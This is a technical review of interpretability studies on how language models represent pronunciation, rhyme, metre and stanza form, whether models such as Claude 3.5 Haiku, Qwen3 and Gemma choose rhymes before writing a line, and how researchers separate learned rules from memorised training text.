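Suvarna's team found an apparently opposite effect of tokenization. LLaMA 2 correctly transcribed 23 per cent of common words that were single tokens and 16 per cent of those that were split (the team used OpenAI's tokenizer to sort the words). The two results may be compatible. A model can store a pronunciation with a whole-word token or work one out from separate letters, but ordinary word pieces often cut across syllables and suit neither method well. Liao and Shi found that the probes performed worse when token boundaries were further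 from syllable boundaries.

### From a word to its rhymes

Researchers have traced information about sound furthest in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, though its training went beyond next-word prediction. McLaughlin and colleagues read speech sounds from its token embeddings and changed its rhymes by swapping the direction for one vowel with that for another. Small shifts sometimes produced a third vowel. When they moved "store" slightly towards the vowel of "bed", the model produced words with the vowel of "see". The same thing happened with other words that have the vowel of "store", so the vowel directions seem to be systematically related.

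The attention head that stood out in their patching experiment, head 13 in layer 12, attends from the end of the prompt to the word that needs a rhyme. To find out what it copies, the team used the logit lens, which scores every token as if an intermediate vector were the model's final output. The highest-scoring tokens sounded like the target word, and some were in other scripts. For "plush" they included an Arabic letter for "sh", for "clean" a Hindi "een", and for "grab" a Japanese "bu". These tokens share no letters with the English words, so matching spellings can't explain them. McLaughlin's team named this component a phoneme mover head. A phoneme is a speech sound that distinguishes one word from another.

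They also collected the head's output for 5,742 words and found the main directions in which it varied. Along these directions, the vowels fell roughly into the order phoneticians use, based on how far forward the tongue is and how open the mouth is, though a few were out of place. Voiced consonants such as "b" differed from their voiceless partners, such as "p", in a consistent way.

It is less clear whether the head's output leads to a correct rhyme. The team inspected 100 words by hand and called the head's output coherent if at least five of its top ten tokens sounded like the target rhyme. The model passed if a correct rhyme was among the top ten tokens in the model's output.

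| | Head's output coherent | Head's output incoherent |
|---|---|---|
| Model gave a rhyme | 55% | 0% |
| Model gave no rhyme | 25% | 18% |

The model thus succeeded on 55 of the 80 words for which the head's output was coherent, or 69 per cent, and on none of the others. McLaughlin and colleagues describe coherent output as a prerequisite, but their ablations count against this, because either of two similar heads could take over from this one. More likely, the model represents the sounds of some words poorly, which would spoil the output of all three heads at once. With all three disabled, only some of the model's answers rhymed.

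Qwen3 also seems to represent rhymes as combinations of smaller parts. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports separate features for a rhyme's vowel and its final consonant. After a line ending in "stayed", the features for the vowel and the "d" together make words such as "laid" more likely. Each feature often responds to several spellings of its sound. A model with such features can handle many rhymes without storing a list for each one. By contrast, *What's the plan?* reports that Gemma 2 9B has a feature that responds to words rhyming with "night" as a group. The two studies used different tools to find features, so the models may not really differ in this way.

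### How often models rhyme

Most studies score rhymes with the CMU Pronouncing Dictionary, which lists the sounds of each word and marks the main stress with a 1:

```
night    N  AY1 T
height   HH AY1 T
weight   W  EY1 T
```

Two words rhyme exactly if they match from the last stressed vowel onwards, as "night" and "height" do. A looser test requires only that vowel to match, so it accepts "craze" and "page". The dictionary has 15 vowels, so two words picked at random from the same source would pass the looser test at least one time in 15.

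*Latent Planning* used 985 opening lines written by Qwen3-32B, to avoid couplets the models might have memorised. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B completed about 60 per cent of them with an exact rhyme and about 80 per cent with a matching vowel. The 8-billion-parameter model matched the vowel more than 70 per cent of the time, and the smaller models did worse. The gap between the exact-rhyme and vowel scores suggests that the models often get the vowel right but the consonant wrong.

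*What's the plan?* makes a broader comparison of 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Under the heading "A rhyming couplet:", each model wrote a second line 50 times for each of 20 opening lines in ten rhyme families. The study checked the last word of each new line against a list of words for the rhyme family, so its rates aren't directly comparable with rates based on the dictionary. Larger models generally rhymed more often than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models more often than their base versions. The base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B were among the weakest.

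Tuning can outweigh a large difference in size. The tuned Gemma 3 1B rhymed more often than the base Llama and Qwen models, and slightly more often than the tuned Qwen3 8B. Gemma's tokenizer may give it an advantage over the other families, since it keeps about 70 per cent of the rhyming words whole, compared with 51 per cent for Llama and Qwen. But the tokenizer can't explain the effects of size and tuning within a family, where all the models share the same one.

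Larger models also do better at identifying rhymes in Modern Greek. In a test in *LLMs Got Rhythm?* (2026), Llama 3.1 averaged 9 per cent with 8 billion parameters and 16 per cent with 70 billion. The best commercial model reached 54 per cent.

### What example verse changes

Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, reports that the base version of Gemma 2 2B never rhymed when its prompt was a single line, but rhymed 78 per cent of the time when a rhyming couplet came before that line. The couplet used a different rhyme from the one the model had to supply. In one prompt, the couplet's lines end in "night" and "light", and the poem continues "She wandered in the dark about, / And found a hidden passage", which the model has to complete with a word such as "out".

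The couplet changes none of the model's parameters and doesn't contain the answer. The model must therefore have been able to connect "about" with "out" before it read the example. What the example changes is the kind of text the model expects. A base model continues a text in whatever way is most probable, and most single lines in its training text have no rhyming partner. Leaving out accidental rhymes, the chance of a rhyme is roughly

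P(rhyme) = P(rhyming verse) × P(rhyme, given rhyming verse).

Suppose the second factor is 0.78 in both cases. If the model gives rhyming verse a probability of 0.05 after a single line, it will rhyme about 4 per cent of the time. If it always writes the most probable continuation, it may never rhyme. A score of zero on a bare prompt is therefore weak evidence that a base model lacks the skill.

The 78 per cent is close to a best case. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, describes it as the highest rate on prompts chosen because they worked. When the test forced rhyme words other than the model's usual ones, rates fell to between 1 and 26 per cent. Words such as "about" and "out" also end in the same letters, so some of these successes may not require knowing how the words sound.

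Writing a whole line is harder than finishing one. In the later study, small base models read three lines of verse and wrote the fourth. The last three rows of the table show results from that test with no intervention on the models.

| Base model | Task | Rhymed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | continue a single line | 0% |
| Gemma 2, 2B | finish the fourth line | 78% at best |
| Gemma 2, 2B | write the fourth line | 31% |
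| Llama 3.2, 1B | write the fourth line | 11% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | write the fourth line | 4% |

The prompts differed between models, and Qwen3 had only one, which called for a rhyme in "-ation". The order of the models is therefore more informative than the exact rates. (When a model settles on its rhyme is a separate question.)

Other evidence suggests that a model can represent a suitable rhyme internally without writing it. In the base Llama 3.2 1B, the logit lens showed rhyming words among the candidates in the middle layers but not in the last. In Gemma 2 2B, Jacopin skipped groups of layers while the model wrote ten couplets. The complete model rhymed in two. It rhymed in seven without layers 5 to 9, and in eight without layers 24 and 25, but in none without layers 22 to 25. Jacopin suggests that layers 5 to 9 mainly predict the format of the text, which competes with the rhyme. Ten couplets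 are too few to be sure, but it is hard to explain why skipping layers would improve the rhyming if the model had not learned to rhyme.

The benefit of instruction tuning may have a similar cause. *What's the plan?* found that the embeddings of rhyming words were about equally similar in the base and tuned versions, so tuning doesn't seem to add much information about sound to the embeddings. It may instead make the model more likely to treat "A rhyming couplet:" as a request, although the study didn't test this.

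### Syllables and stress

Metre is the pattern of stressed and unstressed syllables in a line. "The winter rain came down all night" has eight syllables, with a stress on every second one:

```
the WIN-ter RAIN came DOWN all NIGHT
```

To write a second line in the same metre, a model needs to know the syllables and stresses of every word in it, whereas a rhyme depends only on the last word. Spelling often gives no indication of stress. For example, "record" is stressed on the first syllable as a noun and on the second as a verb.

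Small models have some information about syllables. Liao and Shi trained probes to predict the number of syllables in a word, and the best R² was 0.63 for GPT-2 and 0.66 for GPT-Neo. If the number of syllables has a standard deviation of 1, the typical error for GPT-2 is

√(1 − 0.63) ≈ 0.6 syllables per word.

Independent errors of this size would add up to about 1.6 syllables over a seven-word line, too many for strict metre. The score may also partly reflect word length, since longer words tend to have more syllables.

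Larger models have done badly when asked directly to count syllables. Suvarna and colleagues tested six chat models on 1,000 sentences. LLaMA 2 13B and Mistral 7B were right about 7 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for a method that just counts the letters a, e, i, o and u. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 55 per cent and a human 90 per cent. But the test requires models to add up the syllables and state the total, and small models often can't do this even when counting apples in a list. The low scores therefore don't show that the models lack information about the syllables in each word.

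Neither test measures stress. *Shaer* (2026) describes one way to test metre, applied to a model of the same name that writes Arabic poetry in a requested metre. A separate classifier identifies the metre of each verse, and a majority vote decides the metre of the poem. The evaluation also checks whether the poem has the requested number of half-lines. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable measurement of metre for GPT-2 or Pythia.

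Such a measurement should be feasible in English, because the CMU dictionary marks stress as well as sound. The main difficulty is words of one syllable, whose stress depends on the line. "In", for example, is usually unstressed in prose but can carry a beat in verse. A useful score would also have to separate stress pattern from line length. One of Gemma 2 2B's completions in Jacopin's tests, "Her heart was filled with doubt", alternates perfectly between unstressed and stressed syllables but has only six syllables, while the example poem that Jacopin prints has eight in each line.

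### Line length and stanza form

Chen, Gröner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Diversity in Automatic Poetry Generation*, further trained GPT-2, GPT-Neo and several other models on four-line stanzas by human poets, then compared the shape of 1,000 new stanzas from each model with that of the originals. Because these models were trained on the form, the results don't show what next-word training on general text alone produces.

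The models nearly always wrote four lines, with an average failure rate of 1.5 per cent. Matching the length of human stanzas was harder. Chen's team counted the words in each stanza and measured how far the two distributions overlapped:

overlap = Σ_k min(p_k, q_k),

where p_k and q_k are the shares of human and generated stanzas in length band k. The overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical. Among the English models it ranged from 0.48 for the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, whose stanzas were too short and too uniform, to 0.92 for an older system built for poetry. Smaller models matched human lengths slightly better than larger ones.

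Rhyme schemes were also difficult. Fewer than 15 per cent of the human stanzas had no rhyme at all, but the share was clearly higher for most of the models. Some models learned to write labels for the rhyme scheme and metre before the poem. In English, this reduced the average mismatch with human rhyme schemes from 0.94 to 0.79 (0 would be a perfect match). The labels probably help in a similar way to example verse, by making the form part of the text that the model continues.

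Chen and colleagues conclude that models that read single characters match human rhyme schemes clearly better than models that read words and word pieces. Their results support this in German, where the average mismatch was 0.89 for the character models and 1.06 for the others, but in English the character models did slightly worse, at 0.90 compared with 0.85. The word-piece group included much larger LLaMA models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tokenization. Model size had no clear effect on rhyme schemes.

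Earlier recurrent networks had special parts for verse. DeepSpeare, from 2018, combined a language model with one component for iambic metre and another for rhyme. It rhymed more regularly than the human poets did, leaving fewer than 5 per cent of its stanzas unrhymed.

Chen's team didn't measure the metre of the generated stanzas and left it for future work. Their word counts are a weak substitute, because two lines of seven words can differ by several syllables.

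Qwen3 keeps track of where a line of verse should end. *Latent Planning* identified some features that become active near the end of a line and others that become active at the end, and interventions showed that the second group affects whether the model stops. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly tracks the width of wrapped text, but verse has no fixed width in characters. Qwen3 could be following the number of words, the number of syllables or the grammar of the sentence. Varying these separately in the opening line would help show which one it uses.

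## Whether the rhyme is chosen before the line is written

A model could arrive at a rhyme in two ways. It could write most of the line first and then pick a last word that rhymes and completes the sentence, or it could settle on a word such as "light" before the line begins and choose the other words to lead to it. Researchers call the first method improvisation and the second planning. Both can produce the same couplet, so the finished lines don't show which method the model used.

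Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen, in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning. The first, forward planning, is that the model internally represents a word at least two tokens before writing it, and that this representation causes the model to write the word. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it. For example, a model's activity at "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is" may already represent Austin and cause the model to write "Austin" after "is". This would be forward planning only, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was called.

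A probe's success at predicting the later word does not establish either condition. Hanna and Ameisen had models continue children's stories with a sentence that introduced an animal. In some models, a probe could predict the animal fairly well from the activity at the last token of the prompt. The researchers then replaced all the activity at that token with activity from a story that had led to a different animal. The model switched to that animal less than 10 per cent of the time.

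### The rabbit couplet

The strongest evidence for both kinds of planning comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the commercial model in which Gurnee and colleagues traced character counting. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) prompted it with the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's most probable next line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To trace how the model produced "rabbit", they used a transcoder, a separate network that reproduces the output of the MLPs using features that are easier to interpret, in this case 30 million of them.

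Important features were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, although the researchers had expected to find improvisation. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for possible endings, including "rabbit" and "habit". These ending features later raised the score of "rabbit" at the end of the line.

The team then suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added one for "green", changing one token position at a time. The last word changed only when they intervened at the line break. The "rabbit" features also affected the words leading up to the rhyme, because they promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". With "rabbit" suppressed, the model chose wording that suited "habit" instead. *What's the plan?* gives the example "His hunger was a powerful habit".

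In a broader test, Lindsey and colleagues added the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended the line with that word in 70 per cent of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", adding "green" led the model to write "Upon the meadow's verdant green", a sensible line that doesn't rhyme with "light". The change therefore worked by specifying the final word, not by altering the rhyme the model was trying to match.

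The features may also have changed the topic. One of the printed examples for "rabbit" ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word. Some of the changes earlier in the line could therefore come from the model writing about rabbits without preparing for the last word.

It is also unclear how often Haiku plans without intervention. The 70 per cent figure measures how often the model follows a plan that researchers inserted. Lindsey's team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed some features or the model doesn't always plan.

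### Steering the rhyme in 23 models

Training a transcoder is expensive, so Jim Maar and colleagues used a simpler method on the 23 base and instruction-tuned models whose rhyming they compared in *What's the plan?*. For each of the ten rhyme families, they recorded the models' activity on 85 opening lines. To steer from "-ing" rhymes to "-ight" rhymes, for example, they would add

s = 1.5 × (μ_ight − μ_ing),

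where μ_ight is the average activity at a chosen token in lines that rhyme with "night", and μ_ing is the average at the same place in lines that rhyme with "king". They added the vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it, and kept whichever layer and position worked best.

Most models wrote the new rhyme about as often as they normally wrote the correct one. Only the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rarely rhymed anyway, wrote it much less often. Maar and colleagues conclude that models with at least 1 billion parameters plan their rhymes, though small models do so more weakly.

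The steering result alone doesn't establish that the model chooses the rhyme before writing the line. Every model responded to steering at the last word of the first line, but only Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B responded strongly at the line break. A model that chooses its rhyme only at the end of the second line also needs the last word of the first line to determine which sound to match. If researchers make the activity at "wing" resemble the activity at "light", the model will use "-ight" as the sound to match when it reaches the end of the second line, much as if they had edited the prompt. Steering at that word may therefore change which rhyme is needed without showing when the model chooses its own word.

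This still counts as forward planning by Hanna and Ameisen's definition, since activity at one token determines a word several tokens later. But any model that rhymes by attending to earlier tokens would pass such a test, so the case for planning depends on the words between those two points.

### How Qwen3 finds its rhyme

Qwen3 does seem to refer back to the first line when it produces a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to trace up to 100 successful couplets in each of five instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one couplet, the first line was "Fury burns where calm once stayed", and the largest model completed it with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid".

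The larger models show little sign of planning when they begin the second line. Partway through it, features that track the approaching end of a line become active. These direct attention heads back to the end of the first line, where other features mark the line's end and the rhyme features represent the sound of "stayed". The heads carry this rhyme information into the second line, where it raises the scores of words such as "laid".

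To check each step, Hanna and Ameisen intervened on couplets that the models had already rhymed correctly. When they reversed the end-of-line features in the first line, fewer than 20 per cent of the new lines rhymed, except in the smallest model. Reversing the features for an approaching line end had a similar effect. Strengthening those features early in the second line made most models rhyme more than two tokens too soon, and sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". This is good evidence that an approaching line end triggers the search for a rhyme.

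They also identified the five heads whose attention to the first line depended most on these features, and redirected that attention to the start of the text. The models then rhymed less often, but still 20 to 30 percentage points more than when the features themselves were reversed. Other heads probably carry some of the same information.

Gemma 2 9B uses a similar route. Maar and colleagues found two attention heads in its instruction-tuned version that look back from every token of the second line to the last word of the first line and the line break after it. However, these heads influence the prediction only at certain points, usually late in that second line.

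### Testing the line break in open models

The line break is a better place than the last word of the first line to look for signs that the model chooses its rhyme early, because it contains no word to rhyme with. If changing only the activity at the line break changes the rhyme, the model must have copied information about the rhyme forward before starting the second line. That information could be just the sound to match, so the result wouldn't prove that the model had already chosen a word.

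Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested 14 Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They don't state whether these were base or instruction-tuned versions. They first trained probes to predict the last word of the second line, which came on average eight tokens after the line break. In the larger models, the probes did better at the line break than at the first word of the new line. The advantage grew from 11 percentage points in Gemma 3 1B to 38 in Gemma 3 27B. On ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequencies.

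The probes showed that the information was present, so Ma and Rui used activation patching to test whether the models relied on it. They wrote five pairs of first lines whose last words had similar meanings but different rhymes, such as "fright" and "fear". They ran the model on one line and patched in activity from the other, at either the last word or the line break. The table shows how often the second line rhymed with the line the activity came from when they replaced the activity in every layer. Each figure is based on 100 lines.

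| Model | Last word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen3, 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3, 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama 3, 3B | 87% | 0% |
| Llama 3, 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B relied on the line break. In that model, patching single layers at the last word stopped working around layer 30, just as patching at the line break began to work. The effect at the line break peaked at 63 per cent in layer 33, with a wide uncertainty range (48 to 78 per cent) because there were only five pairs. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of the information from the last word to the line break. When Ma and Rui changed only what these heads copied, 57 per cent of the lines switched rhyme.

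Size alone can't explain this result, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama doesn't use the line break. A model can also use it with fewer than 27 billion parameters, since Maar's team could steer Gemma 2 9B at the line break, which Ma and Rui did not test. In Gemma 2 9B, the feature for words that rhyme with "night" is also active at the line break after the first line of a couplet with that rhyme. It is inactive after the second line, when no further rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is active on the words but not at the line breaks.

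Even in Gemma 3 27B, the line break doesn't entirely replace the last word. The model still rhymed well when Maar and colleagues stopped later tokens from attending to one of the two, but not when they blocked both.

Jacopin tried to reproduce the Haiku experiment in four base models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and two sizes of Qwen3. One test used all but the larger Qwen3. Each model read three lines of verse and wrote the fourth, while Jacopin added a feature for a new rhyme word at the line break before it. In Gemma 2 2B, adding the feature for "around" made the model start the new line with that word in 703 of 720 cases. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which kept the poem's original rhyme.

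The number of lines ending in the new rhyme rose from 21 to 38 out of 720, but only because the model sometimes repeated "around" or rhymed with it. Among lines without the added word, the number fell from 17 to 0. The feature strongly affected the next word but had no lasting effect on the rhyme.

Jacopin may have selected the wrong kind of feature. The selected features directly raise the score of a word, whereas Lindsey's team had traced theirs backwards from a finished rhyme. A plan might also involve features that the transcoder misses. Jacopin therefore ran a patching test on Gemma 2 2B that needed no features. The test used pairs of poems that were identical up to the line break except for the last word of the third line. Jacopin copied all the model's activity at that break from one poem into the other.

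After patching, only 11 of 1,260 new lines used the other poem's rhyme, compared with 4 without patching. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.12), and the test was large enough to detect a rate of about 1.4 per cent. The original rhyme was no less common than before. The activity at the two line breaks differed, so it contained some information about the previous word, but the model didn't use that information to choose the rhyme. The result covers one model, which rhymed on less than a third of these poems.

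### Why the studies seem to disagree

Maar's team reports planning in models with 1 billion parameters, while Jacopin finds no plan at the line break in models up to 2.6 billion. These results are compatible because their main effects come from different tokens. If a small model attends back to the last word of the first line, steering at that word will affect its output, but changes at the line break will not. Ma and Rui observed this combination directly in most of their models.

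| Study | Models | Where researchers changed the activity | Effect on the rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model | line break | the added word ended the line in 70% of cases |
| *What's the plan?* | 23 models, 1B to 32B, base and instruction-tuned | last word or line break | strong at the last word in most models, but at the line break in only two sizes of Gemma |
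| *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B, instruction-tuned | end of the first line | new rhyme in up to 40% of lines |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B, versions not stated | last word or line break | strong at the last word in most models, but at the line break only in Gemma 3 27B |
| Jacopin | four models, 0.6B to 2.6B, base | line break | no clear effect |

The tools differ in what they change. A transcoder feature can stand for one word, Maar's vectors represent a whole family of rhymes, and patching replaces everything at a token. Maar's team also tried to steer towards a single word, using the rhyming pair "light" and "night". Steering at the line break changed the target word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. These models may therefore have the sound of the rhyme available at the line break without having chosen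 a word.

### Whether the words in between fit the rhyme

Maar's team answers the objection that steering only changes the requested rhyme by pointing out that the rest of the line changes too. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". "Bathed in a golden" leads naturally to "light" but would be odd before "sing".

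To measure this, Maar and colleagues removed the last word of each second line and gave the model the rest without the first line, so it had no rhyme to match. If the model still supplied a word from the intended rhyme family, the line's earlier words must have made that family more likely. This happened more often than chance in all 23 models. The team estimated chance from how often words from the other families appeared. Steered lines led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one.

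Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen3 differently. They multiplied the original rhyme features at the end of the first line by −3 and added those of another rhyme at seven times their usual strength. The 14-billion-parameter model then wrote the new rhyme in about 40 per cent of lines, compared with its normal success rate of about 60 per cent. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed. The steered lines departed from the originals earlier than lines produced by ordinary random sampling did in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, but not in the two smallest models.

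Hanna and Ameisen next asked whether the changed words made the new rhyme any easier to reach. Let r be the new rhyme, w₀ the words in the original line before its last word, and w₁ the corresponding words in the steered line. With the steering still on, they compared

P(r | w₁) with P(r | w₀).

The two probabilities were about equal, though the first should have been higher if the models had prepared for the new rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in well under 100 per cent of lines, so better preparation could have raised that figure. With the steering turned off but the words w₁ kept, the models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60 per cent of the time.

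The largest models did show small differences in the expected direction. Still, this result considerably weakens the case for backward planning, because steering can change the words of a line without making it lead any better to the new rhyme. Both studies included instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, so differences between model families can't fully explain the disagreement.

Topic may explain part of the result. The "-ight" lines that Maar's team averaged probably often ended in words such as "light", "night" and "bright", so the steering vector may carry their shared meaning as well as their sound. A line about brightness will tend to end in "light" even if the model hasn't chosen that word in advance. The same problem affects unsteered lines, because a first line that ends in "night" makes a second line about darkness more likely. Comparing the result with other rhyme families doesn't remove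 this effect, because their lines have other topics. Pairs such as "fright" and "fear" would be a better control, because they have similar meanings but different rhymes.

Preparation over a short distance could also explain part of the result. After "And stood for years, enduring", Gemma 2 9B normally continued with "every trick", to rhyme with "brick", but when steered towards "-ain" it favoured "sun and rain". Here the rhyme affects word choice two tokens before the end. Maar's team copied only the steered output of the two rhyme heads into the unsteered model, which recovered 89 per cent of the change in preference between the two endings, and between 59 and 93 per cent in three other examples. This is causal evidence that rhyme information can alter earlier words, but it doesn't show that the model shapes a whole line around its ending.

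Hanna and Ameisen also found signs of short-range planning in Qwen3. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a particular word, such as "night", was active before the model wrote "in the night". They then strengthened such features while the models continued children's stories, which did not have to rhyme. Sometimes the models added a suitable phrase, such as "had a recurring dream" for the word "dream". But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10 per cent of the continuations contained the word, made sense and had earlier words that fitted it.

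### Planning one word ahead

The choice between "a" and "an" is a simpler test of backward planning. The expected completion of "Someone who handles financial records is" is "an accountant". The model has to write the article before the noun, but the correct article depends on the noun's first sound. The rhyme objection doesn't apply, because the prompt contains no word the model could look back to for the answer.

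Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen3 on 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 105 called for "an". The instruction-tuned models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". Accuracy on "an" rose with size and passed 80 per cent only at 14 billion parameters. The small models usually supplied the right noun when given the right article, so they could often identify the noun but could not reliably use it to choose the article before it.

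In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" are active at the word "is". They activate other features that raise the score of "an". Setting the noun features to zero made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by 5 on prompts where a model had failed made "an" much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Strengthening random features didn't help.

A feature for "accountant" raises the score of "an" mostly through intermediate features. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the noun features while holding all the other features constant, the effect was much weaker, so most of it doesn't come from the noun features pointing in a similar direction to the output vector for "an". The model could also be treating "an accountant" as a single expression, but that is less plausible in their second task, where "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" should continue with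 "is 1". The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models always chose "is" when the answer was 1, while weaker models sometimes wrote "are 1 dog".

The article test also provides some evidence about next-word training, because base Qwen3 models did slightly better on it than the instruction-tuned ones, though the base models' training text included many explicit tasks. The instruction-tuned models did much better at choosing between "is" and "are", which also requires subtraction.

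Maar and colleagues found a similar effect in all 23 of their models. When they steered the models at or near the end of a question, for example from a question about an elephant towards the answer "whale", the models wrote "an" less often and "a" more often. In a small follow-up with Gemma 3 27B, the prompt described seven keys, four of which were lost. Steering towards the answer 1 made the model write "is" 93 per cent of the time and "1" 58 per cent of the time. When they added "is" to the prompt without steering, the model never answered "1". The steering must therefore have changed something about the answer itself, not just the verb.

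These abilities don't seem to come from one general planning mechanism, and a model can apparently learn to plan in one setting but not in another. In Gemma 2 9B, the heads that carry rhyme information contribute little to answering questions. In Qwen3, strengthening a noun feature in the middle of a story often makes the model write the noun but seldom makes it put "a" or "an" before it.

### Why next-word training may reward planning only weakly

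Anticipating a later word lowers the loss only if it helps predict the words before it. Suppose that p is the true probability of the next token, given the text so far, and q is the probability from a model that doesn't anticipate the later word. Considering only whether that token appears, predicting p instead of q saves on average

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) nats.

If the next noun is almost certainly "accountant", "an" might have a true probability of 0.9, while a model that uses only the frequencies of the two articles gives it 0.2. Anticipating the noun then lowers the expected loss on the article by about 1.15 nats.

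The reduction in loss is usually much smaller in a couplet, because many endings are possible and each only slightly affects the words before it. Suppose the line has a 30 per cent chance of ending in "rabbit", and the next word is "like" 6 per cent of the time if it does and 2 per cent of the time if it doesn't. The true probability of "like" is then 0.3 × 0.06 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.032. Predicting this instead of 0.02 lowers the average loss by only 0.003 nats, several hundred times less than in the article example. Rhymed couplets are also far rarer than "a" and "an" in ordinary text.

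Waiting until the end of the second line to choose a rhyme puts the model at little disadvantage, because the first line stays in its context. An attention head can retrieve the rhyme as easily at the end of the second line as at the beginning, so a circuit that looks back gets most of the benefit of planning ahead. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning is also hard to learn, since the model has to learn a suitable preparation for each kind of goal. It may therefore learn to plan only after it has exhausted easier ways to reduce its loss.

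The training procedure provides another reason, which Hanna and Ameisen take from work by Bachmann and Nagarajan. During training, the model predicts each token from the real text before it, not from its own earlier predictions, a method called teacher forcing. If the model fails to predict "an", the next example still contains "an", and the model can go on to predict "accountant". In a couplet, it always receives the words the poet used to prepare the rhyme. Predicting those words badly increases its loss, but it never has to finish a line that its own choices have made hard to rhyme.

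Reinforcement learning on a model's own output exposes it to those consequences, so later training might strengthen planning, though the evidence so far is mixed. Maar's planning scores were generally higher for instruction-tuned models, but the base versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B also responded to steering at the line break, and base Qwen3 did better on "a" and "an". None of these studies included GPT-2 or Pythia, whose training stopped at next-word prediction. Patching needs no transcoder, so researchers could run the line-break test on these models, but they would first need to find prompts on which the models rhyme reliably.

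## Telling a general rule from memorised text

A model that writes "an accountant" may have learned that "an" goes before vowel sounds, stored "an accountant" as a common phrase, or done both. GPT-2 Small can work out the initials of invented names, but it could complete "British Broadcasting Corporation (" without doing so, because "BBC" follows those words so often. The question of whether a skill is real or memorised therefore seldom has a single answer. Experiments can settle narrower questions, such as whether the behaviour holds on inputs absent from training, for rare answers as well as common ones, and at greater lengths, or whether one mechanism handles many cases.

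### Searching the training text

Researchers can check whether an answer was in Pythia's training text. A common measure is n-gram novelty, the share of n-word sequences in a model's output that never occur in its training text. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) measured it for models trained on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Of the models' two-word sequences, 2 to 3 per cent were new, compared with 6 per cent in the collection's held-out human text. For three-word sequences, the figures were 17 to 22 per cent for the models and 31 per cent for the human text. Most sequences of five or more words were new, and for sequences longer than six words, the models' text was more novel than the human text.

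*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) found the reverse in Pythia, whose output was less novel than human text for sequences of more than four words and more novel for shorter ones. Pythia's training data, the Pile, is much larger than Wikitext-103, which may explain the difference. Larger models copied more, as did models restricted to their most probable next tokens. A novelty score therefore partly reflects the settings used to generate the text.

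Random text would also get a high originality score, because almost all of its five-token sequences would be new. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 3 × 10²³ such sequences, and Pythia's 300 billion training tokens contain at most 3 × 10¹¹ of them. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) therefore combines originality o with a quality score q in a harmonic mean, 2oq/(o + q). A text with an originality of 0.95 and a quality of 0.10 scores only 0.18.

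A model may also use a general rule to produce a phrase that is common in its training text. "In the night" must occur many thousands of times in the Pile, yet a model may still have chosen it for its rhyme. Searching the training text is more useful when the search is for one particular answer. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) describes tasks in invented languages, such as a variant of English with its own rule for word order. A search of eight open training collections for the tasks' key phrases and answers found only small fragments, such as a paraphrase of just one of the roughly 17 instructions in one set of rules. Models that solve such tasks are unlikely to be recalling whole answers, although a search of open collections can't cover the private training text of a commercial model.

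Researchers can also disguise a familiar input so that the model can no longer identify it. *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026) tests whether models can work out features of a language's grammar from sentences paired with English translations. Gemma 4, a recent open model, could name 64 per cent of the 127 languages when the sentences were in their normal spelling, but none after the researchers replaced the text with a cipher. With normal spelling, the content of the examples made little difference to the model's answers about grammar.

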